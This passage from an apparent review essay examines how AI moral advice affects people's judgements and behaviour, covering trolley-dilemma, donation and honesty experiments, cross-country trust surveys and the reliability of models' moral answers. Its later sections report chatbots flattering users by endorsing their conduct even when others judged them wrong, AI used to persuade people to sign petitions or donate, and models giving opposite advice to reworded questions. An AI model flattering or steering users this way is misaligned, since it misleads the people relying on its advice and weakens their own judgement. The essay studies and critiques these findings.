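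It is also less certain than the title suggests that the persuasion lasted. Suppose someone would usually rate the teacher's act 7, but gives it 8 because she is in a bad mood. The chatbot argues for leniency because 8 is above 5. Two weeks later she gives her usual 7, and the study counts the drop as lasting persuasion. This is regression to the mean, a particular risk here because the first rating determined which way the chatbot argued.

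The researchers checked for this by looking separately at high and low ratings of acts the chatbot hadn't discussed. These ratings barely changed within the session, which is good evidence that regression didn't cause the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings of undiscussed acts fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the difference the chatbot had made between discussed and undiscussed acts was shrinking. Comparing the first rating with the last would settle the matter, but the researchers' two-week comparison starts from the second rating.

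The chatbot also always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Thinking about any act for five minutes might make people's views less extreme, and the control conversations, about cats and dogs, gave them no reason to think about the act. A chatbot that discussed the case without taking a side would have been a better control.

The immediate shift is believable even with 53 participants, because each person rated acts under both conditions and Lyu and colleagues found a similar shift with a different model. But the sample is too small to show how much of the shift remained after two weeks. Participants' views on punishment changed only slightly after the conversations, and the overall effect had disappeared by the follow-up. This may be because the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, but it is still a reason not to assume that people who judge an act differently will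 also want to treat the offender differently.

### When the AI contradicts people

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, studied what happens when an AI opposes a judgement that someone has just made. The participants were 56 adults aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83, all in Japan. They judged the switch and bridge versions of the trolley problem on a six-point scale. An experimenter then reminded them of each answer and played a recording of ChatGPT producing arguments for the opposite view. The participants read these arguments aloud and then judged again.

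Participants reversed their judgement 32% of the time in the switch version and 37% in the bridge version. A reversal meant crossing the middle of the scale, so a move from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted. The rates were 39% and 41% for older adults, and 23% and 32% for younger adults. The difference between the age groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), although older adults moved significantly further along the scale in the switch version. In the bridge version, the older adults who reversed their judgement had scored lower on most of the cognitive tests.

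General trust in AI did not predict who would reverse. This fits the earlier finding that stated trust is a poor guide to how much AI influences people, though a study of 130 people would probably have detected only a fairly strong link. People were more likely to reverse if they had found the original judgement difficult and, in the switch version, if they had felt less confident about it.

Nobody in the study heard the same arguments from a human, and nobody judged the dilemmas a second time without hearing any, so the results don't show that AI overturns a third of people's moral judgements. Some people near the middle of the scale would probably have crossed it anyway, and reading an argument aloud in front of an experimenter may create pressure to agree with it. The age comparison is also uncertain because 84% of the younger adults had used an LLM before, compared with 12% of the older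 ones, who may have been responding to the novelty of the technology. Tamura and colleagues did not preregister the study and describe its tests as exploratory.

### What opposite advice does

*Robots in the moral loop* shows how quickly an adviser can undo a change they caused by arguing the other side, which did not happen in the two-week studies. Sixty-two US military cadets, with an average age of 19, spent three months in a command exercise with either a robot or a human adviser, who helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets. At the end, the cadets faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options. Sacrificing all the soldiers would save every civilian but kill about 6 million people, while sacrificing all the civilians would kill about 4 million. The other three options were compromises.

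The adviser first gave a written recommendation to minimise total deaths. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The same adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original answer. Across the whole group, 19 cadets gave a final answer that was more protective of civilians than their first, and only one gave a final answer that was less protective.

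The cadets were therefore easy to sway in both directions, though the second recommendation had the advantage of matching what many of them already believed. No group judged the dilemma three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again. The researchers conclude that the robot was as influential as the human. The percentages are almost identical, but with groups this small the true difference could be more than 25 percentage points either way.

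The study is also weaker evidence about long relationships than its three-month length suggests, because the adviser gave practical help during that time and moral advice in one session at the end. It also doesn't show how the cadets would behave in a war, since they chose from a list on a questionnaire.

### Real signatures and real money

AI can change behaviour when that is its task. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition after an AI argued for it in conversation. The petitions concerned issues such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. The AI also changed people's attitudes, but its effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated. Most research on moral advice measures changes in judgement and leaves readers to assume that behaviour will follow, which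 this result gives reason to doubt.

In the final experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI raised more than three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. This may be partly because AI can write more, and faster. In the paper's earlier experiments, on attitudes to public policy, the AI averaged 294 words per reply and elite debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it.

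These models were given a goal that a person asking for advice might not share. A fundraiser's chatbot is supposed to get the user to donate, while a person who asks a general-purpose chatbot whether to donate presumably wants help deciding. Large persuasion effects show what AI could do when someone uses it to persuade, but not that ordinary advice has the same effect.

### Asking for advice about a donation

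Maier and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary use. They entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked them how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. One group decided alone. The others stated a provisional amount, then discussed it in a live text chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant before making their final decision. The researchers truthfully told them whether their adviser would be ChatGPT or a person. They explained the lottery to ChatGPT and instructed it to stay on the subject, but gave it no position to defend.

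People much preferred the AI. On seven-point scales, they rated its trustworthiness at 5.6 and the human advisers' at 4.4, and they found its advice more convincing, by 5.0 to 3.5. This is the opposite of the usual penalty for AI advisers, but the studies made different comparisons. Myers and Everett put two labels on identical advice, whereas Maier and colleagues' advisers wrote their own. ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, and the humans, who were paid participants and not experts, wrote 65. More than a third of the people with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI, but excluding them barely changed the results.

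People also thought the AI was more likely than human advisers to agree with them, and the transcripts support this. ChatGPT endorsed the person's plan in 87% of its conversations and never challenged it outright, while human advisers endorsed the plan in 47% of theirs and challenged it outright in 3%. Participants did not seem to mind, since those who found an adviser more sycophantic tended to find the adviser less manipulative, whether human or AI.

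Yet the donations did not differ significantly. People who had talked to ChatGPT gave an average of £25.80, those who had talked to a person gave £28.30, and those who had decided alone gave £30.40. Adjusting for people's provisional amounts did not change the comparison between ChatGPT and human advisers.

The advisers' suggestions help to explain this. ChatGPT suggested an amount in 64% of its conversations and the human advisers did in 33%, but the average amounts were almost the same, at £36.70 and £35.90. When the researchers gave the model the decision directly, it donated the full £97 in all 20 attempts, much more than it recommended to real people. So what a model would do itself may be a poor guide to what it tells users to do.

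### Advice to lie for money

An older experiment found that advice can change behaviour without any conversation. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Each point reported was worth 50p, and one person in ten was paid. The researchers couldn't tell whether any one person had lied, but honest reports would have averaged 3.5.

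Before rolling, most participants read a short text that encouraged them either to be honest or to report a high number. Other participants had written some of these texts, and GPT-J, a small language model by today's standards, had generated the rest. The table shows the average number reported by people who weren't told whether a person or the model had written their text.

| Advice | AI-written | Human-written |
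|---|---|---|
| Encouraged lying | 4.60 | 4.59 |
| Encouraged honesty | 4.01 | 3.93 |

People who read no advice reported an average of 3.99, so they were already lying a little. Advice to lie made people lie more, and those who knew an AI had written it reported an average of 4.62. Advice to be honest made no clear difference, and neither did telling people whether a human or an AI had written the advice.

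The task may partly explain why AI advice appeared to corrupt people but not improve them. Without advice, the average report was only about 0.5 above the honest level but 2 below the maximum, so advice to lie could raise reports much further than advice to be honest could lower them. The margin of error is also wide enough that the AI's advice to be honest could have halved the lying.

Advice to lie may have worked by giving people an excuse. Participants who read it thought overreporting was more common and more acceptable than did those who read advice to be honest. But they gave these opinions after reporting their roll, so they may have been justifying what they had just done.

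### Why advice changed the reports but not the donations

Leib and colleagues chose which way each text would push people, while Maier and colleagues let the direction depend on the conversation. If an adviser persuades one person to give £20 more and another to give £20 less, the average stays the same even though both have changed their behaviour. Some of this probably happened, since a few people changed their donation by more than £50. But the amounts people named before the chat accounted for a little over two-thirds of the variation in final donations, so the conversations seem mostly not to have changed people's plans.

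This makes sense if ChatGPT usually endorsed those plans. An adviser who agrees with your plan may earn your trust, but gives you little reason to change it. People in the donation experiment trusted the AI and ended up close to their original plans, whereas people in the experiments on written advice moved towards the AI's advice despite distrusting it. How much an adviser changes behaviour may depend less on trust than on whether it recommends something people weren't already planning to do.

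Self-interest could also matter, because lying earned people more money and the advice gave them a reason to do it. If people mainly use advice as permission to be selfish, an agreeable chatbot should reduce donations. The group that talked to ChatGPT did give £4.60 less than the group that decided alone, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaded people to give money away. That experiment and the donation study both involved real gifts to charity, and in both the AI probably wrote far more than the humans did. The most obvious difference is that Hackenburg and colleagues' AI was instructed to raise money. The charities and the human advisers also differed, so the instructions may not fully explain why the results differed.

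The donation study was also fairly small, with about 140 people in each group, so it was likely to detect only differences of about £8 or more. Its results are consistent with ChatGPT having reduced donations by as much as £10 or raised them by £1, compared with deciding alone. Leib and colleagues found that advice to lie had an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, which would be about £10 in this study. The study could therefore have missed a modest effect of the chatbot, but it is unlikely to have missed one that large.

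Participants in these experiments had little at stake. Signing a petition takes only a signature. Reporting a die roll as one higher than it was earned 5p on average, because the researchers paid only one person in ten, and the donors would give up part of their £97 only if they won the lottery. The man who keeps his promise to his uncle loses $100 for certain, and none of these experiments shows whether a chatbot's advice would be enough to make him keep it.

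## Do trust and influence differ between countries?

General trust in AI varies widely between countries, but it is much less clear whether people in some countries also defer more to its moral advice. The few experiments outside the usual British and American samples mostly find that AI and human advice have similar influence. But these experiments are too small, or too different from each other, to rank countries by how easily an AI changes people's minds.

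### Twelve countries taken together

The largest of these experiments, *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*, was led by Scott Claessens of the University of Kent and had 6,896 participants in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. According to a review by Everett and colleagues, including Claessens, people moved about as far towards AI advice as towards human advice.

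Utilitarian advice hardly moved German speakers in Wolff's first experiment but persuaded many Americans in Krügel and colleagues' bridge dilemma. The 12-country result for deontological advice is closer to Wolff's, and it comes from a much wider range of people. Utilitarian advice may still have some effect, but it seems to have less than deontological advice.

The result for trust is harder to interpret. According to the study's published summary, people trusted humans more than AI "particularly when" the advice was utilitarian. Taken literally, this means that utilitarian advice lowers trust in AI advisers more than in human ones. Myers and Everett found no clear sign of that in Britain, where being an AI and giving utilitarian advice each lowered trust, and the two effects roughly added together. The phrase "particularly when" could also be a loose description of two separate effects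 like these.

The summary gives results for the 12 countries together, which can hide a lot of variation between them. Even with almost 7,000 participants, differences between countries would be hard to detect, because each country had only about 575 on average. If half of those rated a human adviser and the other half rated an AI, the gap in trust within one country would have a margin of error of about 0.16 standard deviations, and the difference between two countries' gaps would have a margin of about 0.23. In earlier experiments, people trusted the AI less by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the gap in one country was twice that size, there would be only a slightly better than even chance of detecting that it differed from a country with the usual gap.

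Differences in influence are harder still to detect, because comparing opposite advice under human and AI labels takes four groups in each country. With about 144 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference in influence between human and AI advice is about a third of a standard deviation in a single country. Asking each person about several dilemmas would narrow these margins, but probably not enough to rank countries. Some apparent differences between countries may also be false, because twelve countries make 66 pairs, and about three pairs would look significantly different by chance even if all the countries were the same.

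### The trolley problem in Japan

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran a modified version of the first ChatGPT trolley experiment with participants in Japan. GPT-4 wrote several pieces of advice for each side, and Ikeda chose texts that eight students had rated about equally persuasive. Participants read one of these texts, credited either to ChatGPT or to an expert in morality, and said whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. About 450 people judged each of the two versions of the dilemma. A separate survey of 111 people a few weeks earlier showed how people answered without advice.

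In the switch version, 50.5% of people who received no advice approved of the sacrifice. Advice moved answers in both directions, whichever of the two labels it carried. If advice for and against the sacrifice had equally large effects, the reported test statistic implies that approval differed by roughly 30 percentage points between people who read opposite advice.

In the bridge version, 22.5% of people who got no advice approved of pushing the stranger, and advice made no significant difference. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the test statistic implies that no two groups differed by more than about 15 points. In the original experiment, approval differed by 38 points between people given opposite advice labelled as ChatGPT's, and by 55 points when the advice was labelled as human.

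Ikeda suggests that Japanese people may be particularly hard to argue out of their bad feeling about pushing someone to their death, and cites advertising research for the idea that emotion may matter more to persuasion in Asia than in the West. Another Japanese study makes this less likely. After reading ChatGPT's counterarguments, Tamura and colleagues' participants reversed their judgement about as often in the bridge version as in the switch version. If they were unusually hard to persuade about pushing someone, they would probably have reversed less often in the bridge version.

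The difference may have more to do with which participants each study analysed. Ikeda included everyone, while Krügel and colleagues excluded many, which may have exaggerated the effect of the advice. In the invented example given earlier, such exclusions produced a gap of 25 points by themselves. Very roughly, subtracting 25 points from the American gaps would leave about 13 under the ChatGPT label and 30 under the human one. Only the first figure fits the Japanese result, so the exclusions could explain a good part of the difference between the two studies, but probably not all of it.

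Another possibility is that advice works best when opinion is evenly split, as it was in the switch version. Ikeda's other tasks give some evidence against this. In one, people chose between a male surgeon with 20 years' experience and a female surgeon with 30. Only 21.6% of those who read no advice chose the man, almost the same share as approved of pushing the stranger, yet advice to choose him increased that share. Choosing a less experienced surgeon is hardly comparable to killing someone, though, and people may have firmer views about the killing.

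The ChatGPT label made a difference in only one of Ikeda's tasks, a choice between 90,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in a year. Advice to take the 90,000 yen persuaded people when it was attributed to an expert, but not when the same words were attributed to ChatGPT. Ikeda wonders whether people distrusted an AI that recommended the smaller sum. This was one result among many, and the choice wasn't a moral one.

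### Drone missions in India and the OECD

The Japanese study had no Western participants, and it is hard to compare with the American one because the two differ in their texts, years and procedures. In *From OECD to India*, Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023) gave nearly the same task to 351 people from countries in the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, and to 302 people in India. Nearly three-quarters of the OECD group were in Europe, and most of the others were in North America.

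Participants operated a simulated drone, either to rescue people or to defend against terrorists, and had 30 seconds for each decision. They had to choose between saving more people on average and having a better chance of saving at least one person. For example, one option might have a 50% chance of saving ten people and the other a 90% chance of saving four. The first saves more people on average (five rather than 3.6) but is much more likely to save nobody. People can reasonably disagree about which is right. Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI. Some received a recommendation, while others monitored the expert's decision and could overrule it.

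Participants then rated how capable and reliable each expert was, and how ethical and sincere. These ratings correspond to Everett and colleagues' distinction between performance trust and moral trust. The table shows the average scores implied by the paper's regressions.

| | India, AI | India, human | OECD, AI | OECD, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the expert's capacity | 5.22 | 5.46 | 5.66 | 5.14 |
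| Moral trust | 4.99 | 5.64 | 4.35 | 4.98 |

OECD participants thought the AI was the more capable expert, while Indian participants slightly favoured the human. But both groups placed more moral trust in the human, by nearly the same margin (0.65 in India and 0.63 in the OECD sample).

The paper's text doesn't always match its regressions. The text reports that Indian participants had less moral trust in both experts, but the regression shows they had more. It also reports a larger gap in moral trust between the human and AI experts in the OECD sample, but the statistical test showed no difference between the samples. The finding that the gap is similar in both samples is therefore safer than any claim about which group is more trusting.

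Participants also followed the AI and human experts about equally often, with a difference of no more than one percentage point in each sample and a margin of error of about four points. The difference may be small only because neither expert had much influence. The experts recommended the safer option half the time and the option with the higher average half the time, and never recommended a clearly poor one. Someone who ignored them and always picked one of the two sensible options would have agreed with them 50% of the time. The regressions imply that participants agreed with them about 54% of the time in the OECD sample and 53% in India. The experts' real influence could be larger than these figures suggest, because people who ignored them might sometimes have picked the poor option and so agreed with them less than half the time. The study can't settle this because it had no group that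 received no advice.

The clearest difference between the groups was in whom they held responsible. On a scale from 1 to 7, Indian participants rated the AI's responsibility for the outcome at about 4.5 and OECD participants at about 2.6. Indian participants also blamed the AI's programmers and sellers more than OECD participants did. Both groups still rated their own responsibility close to 6, whichever expert had advised them. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people in a more collectivist society spread responsibility over everyone who contributed to a decision, and that this may extend to machines.

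The groups also differed in age, gender and education. The OECD participants were 25 years old on average, 58% were women and 36% had studied mathematics. The Indian participants were 35 on average, 24% were women and 81% had studied mathematics. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the results for trust. But the researchers recruited the OECD participants through Prolific and the Indian participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of living in India from the effect of using Mechanical Turk.

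### Friends, strangers and chatbots

Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, compared AI with friends, relatives and strangers instead of with experts. They asked 289 people in China and 288 in the United States to rate their trust in each from 1 to 5.

| Who or what people rated | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Family, familiar relatives and close friends | 4.53 | 4.37 |
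| AI with a physical body, such as a robot | 4.05 | 3.46 |
| AI without one, such as a chatbot | 3.87 | 3.26 |
| Ordinary friends and unfamiliar relatives | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Strangers | 2.34 | 2.29 |

In both the United States and China, people trusted AI less than those closest to them and more than strangers. Americans trusted chatbots and similar software about as much as ordinary friends, while Chinese participants trusted such software considerably more than ordinary friends, by 0.66 points.

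The Chinese participants probably did trust AI more, because only the ratings of AI differ much between the two countries. The ratings of friends and strangers are almost identical. If the Chinese participants had simply preferred higher numbers, they should have rated other people higher too.

The ratings don't show what people trusted the AI to do. The researchers' examples of AI with a body included robotic vacuum cleaners, smart speakers and military robots. A person can trust a vacuum cleaner to clean the floor and a cousin to keep a secret, and give both a 4. These ratings are weak evidence of which of the two she would ask about a promise to an uncle, and no evidence of whether she'd take the advice.

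### Why enthusiasm for AI doesn't predict deference

General surveys find larger differences between countries than these experiments do. Everett and colleagues cite a systematic review in which average trust in AI ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. They also cite a survey of 48,340 people that found more trust in emerging economies such as Nigeria, India and Egypt. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analyses a survey of 30,994 internet users in 35 countries from the summer of 2023. The survey asked whether people would let an AI be their companion, their doctor or their child's teacher, or would talk to one about a minor mental health problem. Countries differed by nearly 30 percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics such as optimism, anxiety and loneliness.

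Results from India and Japan suggest that people in countries more enthusiastic about AI don't necessarily defer more to it on moral questions. India is among the more trusting countries in the large survey, but the Indian participants in the drone experiment trusted the AI no more overall than the OECD participants did, and they trusted the human more. Japan is among the less trusting countries in the systematic review, yet in the switch dilemma Japanese participants took advice from ChatGPT much as they took it from an expert.

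One reason is that "AI" covers many different things. In the 35-country survey, people were most willing to accept an AI companion, followed by a mental health adviser, a teacher and then a doctor. According to Everett and colleagues, people in different cultures also rank AI systems differently. Someone who is keen on AI in hospitals may not want to ask it whether to keep a promise, and a poll about AI in general can't measure the two attitudes separately.

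Another reason is that the gap in trust depends on people's opinion of human advisers as well as of AI. If people in one country rate human advisers at 80 out of 100 and AI at 70, while people in another rate them at 60 and 50, the first country rates AI 20 points higher, but both rate it 10 points below human advisers. A preference for AI can also come from low expectations of people. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people from more corrupt countries showed a greater preference for algorithms over human decision-makers, which may reflect a lower opinion of officials rather than an especially high opinion of algorithms.

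Trust in AI doesn't seem to predict how much AI advice influences people within the same country either. Ikeda asked participants what they would have chosen without the advice, and counted a different answer as a change of mind. Among the 906 who saw the ChatGPT label, across all four tasks, those who trusted AI more were not significantly more likely to report a change. People who often doubted their own decisions were more likely to report one, whether the advice came from ChatGPT or an expert. This measure only counts influence that people noticed, and Krügel and colleagues found that they often don't. The estimate is also imprecise, and each extra point of trust on the seven-point scale could have raised the odds of a change by as much as 45%. But Tamura and colleagues, who recorded people's actual answers before and after the advice, also found no link between changes in those answers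 and general trust in AI.

In the 35-country survey, the best predictor of willingness to hand a role to an AI was trust in online information in general. People who believe most of what they read online may also check a chatbot's moral advice less carefully. If they are more common in countries that are enthusiastic about AI, deference could be more common there too. This is a guess, because the survey had no questions about moral advice.

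Enthusiasm could also affect a chatbot's influence by changing how many people ask it for advice. If a chatbot changed the minds of one in ten people who asked it for moral advice in every country, it would change the minds of 4% of the population in a country where 40% asked, and 1% in a country where 10% asked. Its influence on moral opinion would be four times as large in the first country, even though people in both were equally easy to persuade.

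### What makes countries hard to compare

Everett and colleagues warn that differences between countries may come from who took part, how people use rating scales, or questions that don't measure the same thing in every country.

Comparing ratings of human and AI advisers within each country corrects for a tendency to rate everything slightly higher, because both ratings rise together, but it doesn't correct for a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. For example, someone might rate a human adviser 6 out of 7 and an AI 5. In a country where people keep their answers half as far from the midpoint of 4, someone with the same feelings would answer 5 and 4.5, so the gap in trust would look half as large. Questions with two answers, such as whether it is right to push the stranger, avoid this problem, but advice can change fewer answers where nearly everyone already agrees with it.

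Zhang and colleagues' study shows that a questionnaire can work much worse in one country than in another. It included four questions about people's general willingness to trust others. When several questions measure one trait, people who score high on one should also tend to score high on the rest. Researchers summarise this with a number called Cronbach's alpha, and usually want it to be at least 0.7. It was 0.72 in China and 0.26 in the United States, which implies average correlations between the questions of about 0.39 and 0.08, so the American answers hardly measured a single trait.

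Zhang and colleagues argue that Chinese people judge AI with a body partly as they would judge a person, while Americans treat any AI as a tool. Part of their evidence is that general willingness to trust others helped to explain trust in AI with a body in China but not in the United States. However, the questionnaire measured willingness to trust much less reliably in the United States, and a noisy measure makes any correlation look weaker. If the true correlation between willingness to trust and trust in AI were 0.30 in both countries, it would show up as about 0.25 in China and 0.15 in the United States. Some of the apparent cultural difference may therefore come from the questionnaire's failure in the United States.

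Two bilingual researchers translated the materials with ChatGPT's help, then translated them back to check the meaning. This catches mistakes in wording, but people in different countries can still interpret a correct translation differently. One question was about whether people prefer to trust others even though they sometimes suffer for it. Zhang and colleagues think Chinese participants may have interpreted this as a question about how people ought to behave, and Americans as a question about when trusting people is sensible. The same could happen with the labels in experiments on moral advice. "An expert in morality" might suggest a philosopher to one reader and a priest to another, and their trust in AI would then look higher or lower depending on whom they had in mind.

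Online samples also make countries harder to compare because they draw on different parts of each population. About 96% of Zhang and colleagues' Chinese participants had an undergraduate degree or higher, compared with 71% of the Americans, and both groups were in their late twenties on average. The 35-country survey balanced its samples for age, gender and region but reached only internet users, who are much less representative of the population in some countries than in others.

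Differences in familiarity with AI can also be mistaken for cultural differences. In the Chinese sample, people who had been deceived more in their lives trusted chatbots and similar software less. This link disappeared when the researchers accounted for how often people used AI, which they could do for only about half of the sample. The smaller sample may explain why the link disappeared, but how often people use AI might also explain other differences that researchers attribute to collectivism or tradition. AI use also changes quickly. The American trolley experiment took place in 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the Japanese one took place in 2024, when far more people had tried a chatbot. Any difference between their results could be due to this change rather than to culture.

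In everyday life, people in different countries use different chatbots and ask in different languages, so they may get different answers to the same question. Experimenters who want to know whether readers differ should remove this variation by giving everyone the same text. But people who find that text equally persuasive could still get very different advice at home. Even the same chatbot could have more influence in one country than in another, because models' moral answers tend to lean towards Western views, which are closer to what people already believe in some places than in others.

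## How reliable is the moral advice that people defer to?

AI moral advice is often thoughtful, but its most important flaws are hard to see in a single answer. A model may recommend the opposite course when someone words the question differently, take the user's side because he is the one asking, or misjudge what people in his country care about. All of these answers can read well, so someone using the "good enough" heuristic would notice absurd advice but probably miss these flaws.

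### Opposite answers to the same question

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) and 285 people from a representative US sample on 13 realistic moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. People also have this preference for inaction, which psychologists call omission bias, but it was stronger in the models.

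The models also leaned towards answering "no", so a change of wording could reverse their advice. Both biases persisted when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas and when they used everyday conflicts from Reddit, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same lean towards "no" on questions that aren't about morality, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing.

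*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents 218 pairs of questions that test for omission bias. In one pair, a doctor's colleague is illegally giving vital medicine to poor patients for free. The two versions differ only in what will happen if the doctor does nothing. Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from Meta, answered "no" to both versions.

| Situation | Question | Answer | Result of following it |
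|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reported the colleague | Will you report the colleague? | No | The patients keep getting the medicine |
| A report will go ahead unless the doctor withdraws it | Will you withdraw the report? | No | The colleague faces an investigation and the supply probably stops |

Either answer would seem reasonable to someone who saw only that one, but a doctor who followed the first would protect the patients' supply, and one who followed the second would probably end it.

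A preference for inaction isn't always a mistake. Many deontologists think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone could argue that withdrawing a report is worse than never making one. It is much harder to defend a model that says "no" both when asked whether it approves of an action and when asked whether it opposes it.

The biases may come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In their last study, Cheung and colleagues found both biases in a version of Llama 3.1 trained for chat, but not in the version without that training. Companies commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Someone who rates one answer at a time can't see that a differently worded question would have got the opposite answer, so the ratings do little to make the model consistent.

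### Have newer models improved?

Lee and colleagues also tested five mostly newer models. The table shows how often each model chose inaction in both versions of a dilemma, action in both, or the same outcome in both. Choosing the same outcome is the consistent response.

| Model | Inaction twice | Action twice | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | Under 1% | 82% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22% | 2% | 76% |
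| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 73% |

A model that was merely erratic would choose action twice about as often as inaction twice. GPT-4o and Grok fit that pattern fairly well, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose inaction twice in 39 pairs and action twice in only one. This doesn't prove a bias towards inaction, because "no" always meant inaction in this test and the model may simply have tended to answer "no".

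These rates are also higher than they would be for typical moral questions, because the researchers kept only dilemmas on which AI personas representing five ethical theories disagreed. In a random sample from the full set of 657 dilemmas, the five models chose inaction twice about 8% of the time on average, compared with 17% in the selected set.

The models also had to answer with a single word. When Lee and colleagues let eight other models reason step by step before answering, the rate of choosing inaction both times fell from 30% to 14% on average. But the rate of choosing action both times rose from 6% to 14%, so consistent answers increased only from 64% to 72%. Asking for a tentative answer and then the best case against it, as a careful user might, raised omission bias to 40%.

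In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas and collected 1.35 million answers. Huang asked each model whether it approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed it. A model that always says "no" scores -1, one that always says "yes" scores +1, and one that answers consistently scores 0. Without reasoning first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored -0.91, meaning it said "no" to almost everything, although some of the data planned for that model were missing. Reasoning first moved its score 0.70 closer to zero.

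GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, had a bias score close to zero on the yes-or-no questions. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, it leaned towards affirming whatever the question proposed, by 0.42 on a similar scale. It leaned towards approving when asked if it approved, and towards opposing when asked if it opposed. With more reasoning, the bias fell to 0.22. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases of any kind at its maximum reasoning setting, but newer models weren't reliably better than older ones.

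Most people don't ask a chatbot for a one-word answer, which helps reliability. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words, they nearly always chose one course of action, and their choices agreed well with their ratings of the same options on numerical scales. However, his prompts described both courses. A user who asks "Should I report her?" proposes only one, so the wording of ordinary questions may still influence which course the model chooses.

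### Taking the user's side

A chatbot's advice can also depend on who is asking. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the posters' conduct 51% of the time on average.

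The Decoder describes an example from the study in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. That answer is polite and fluent, and the person who asked would have had little reason to question it.

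A model that chose at random would endorse half of these Reddit posters, so the 51% doesn't prove sycophancy by itself. Better evidence comes from about 3,000 general requests for advice, where humans endorsed the asker's conduct 39% of the time and the models' rate was about 48 percentage points higher. Cheng and colleagues summarise their results as AI affirming users "49% more often than humans". This also appears to mean percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero.

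These rates leave out answers that took no clear side. On the general requests, the typical model took a side 885 times out of 3,027, so noncommittal answers were more common than endorsements.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how endorsing people's behaviour affects them. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

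| Experiment | Belief in being right, after endorsement | Willingness to repair, after endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | 2.04 points higher | 1.45 points lower |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | 1.53 points higher | 1.03 points lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 1.04 points higher | 0.49 points lower |

When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Yet participants rated the endorsing replies higher and trusted their source more.

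The second experiment also varied whether replies were labelled as written by a human or an AI. Participants rated the source's integrity about a point higher when they thought a human had written the reply, but the label made no significant difference to how much the reply affected them. Experiments on everyday dilemmas found the same gap between trust and influence, and this experiment found it with flattering advice too.

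None of the three experiments had a neutral group, so some or all of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took neutral replies as quiet approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people the chatbot endorsed may have been in the right. The results are better evidence that a chatbot's verdict changes how people see their own conflicts than that endorsement always leaves them worse off.

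*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, but mainly examines how people experience talking to other humans. It's also unclear how well test results match the behavior of the apps people use. Researchers often send prompts directly to a model, while a consumer app may add hidden instructions about tone and safety. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), these two routes produce different amounts of sycophancy.

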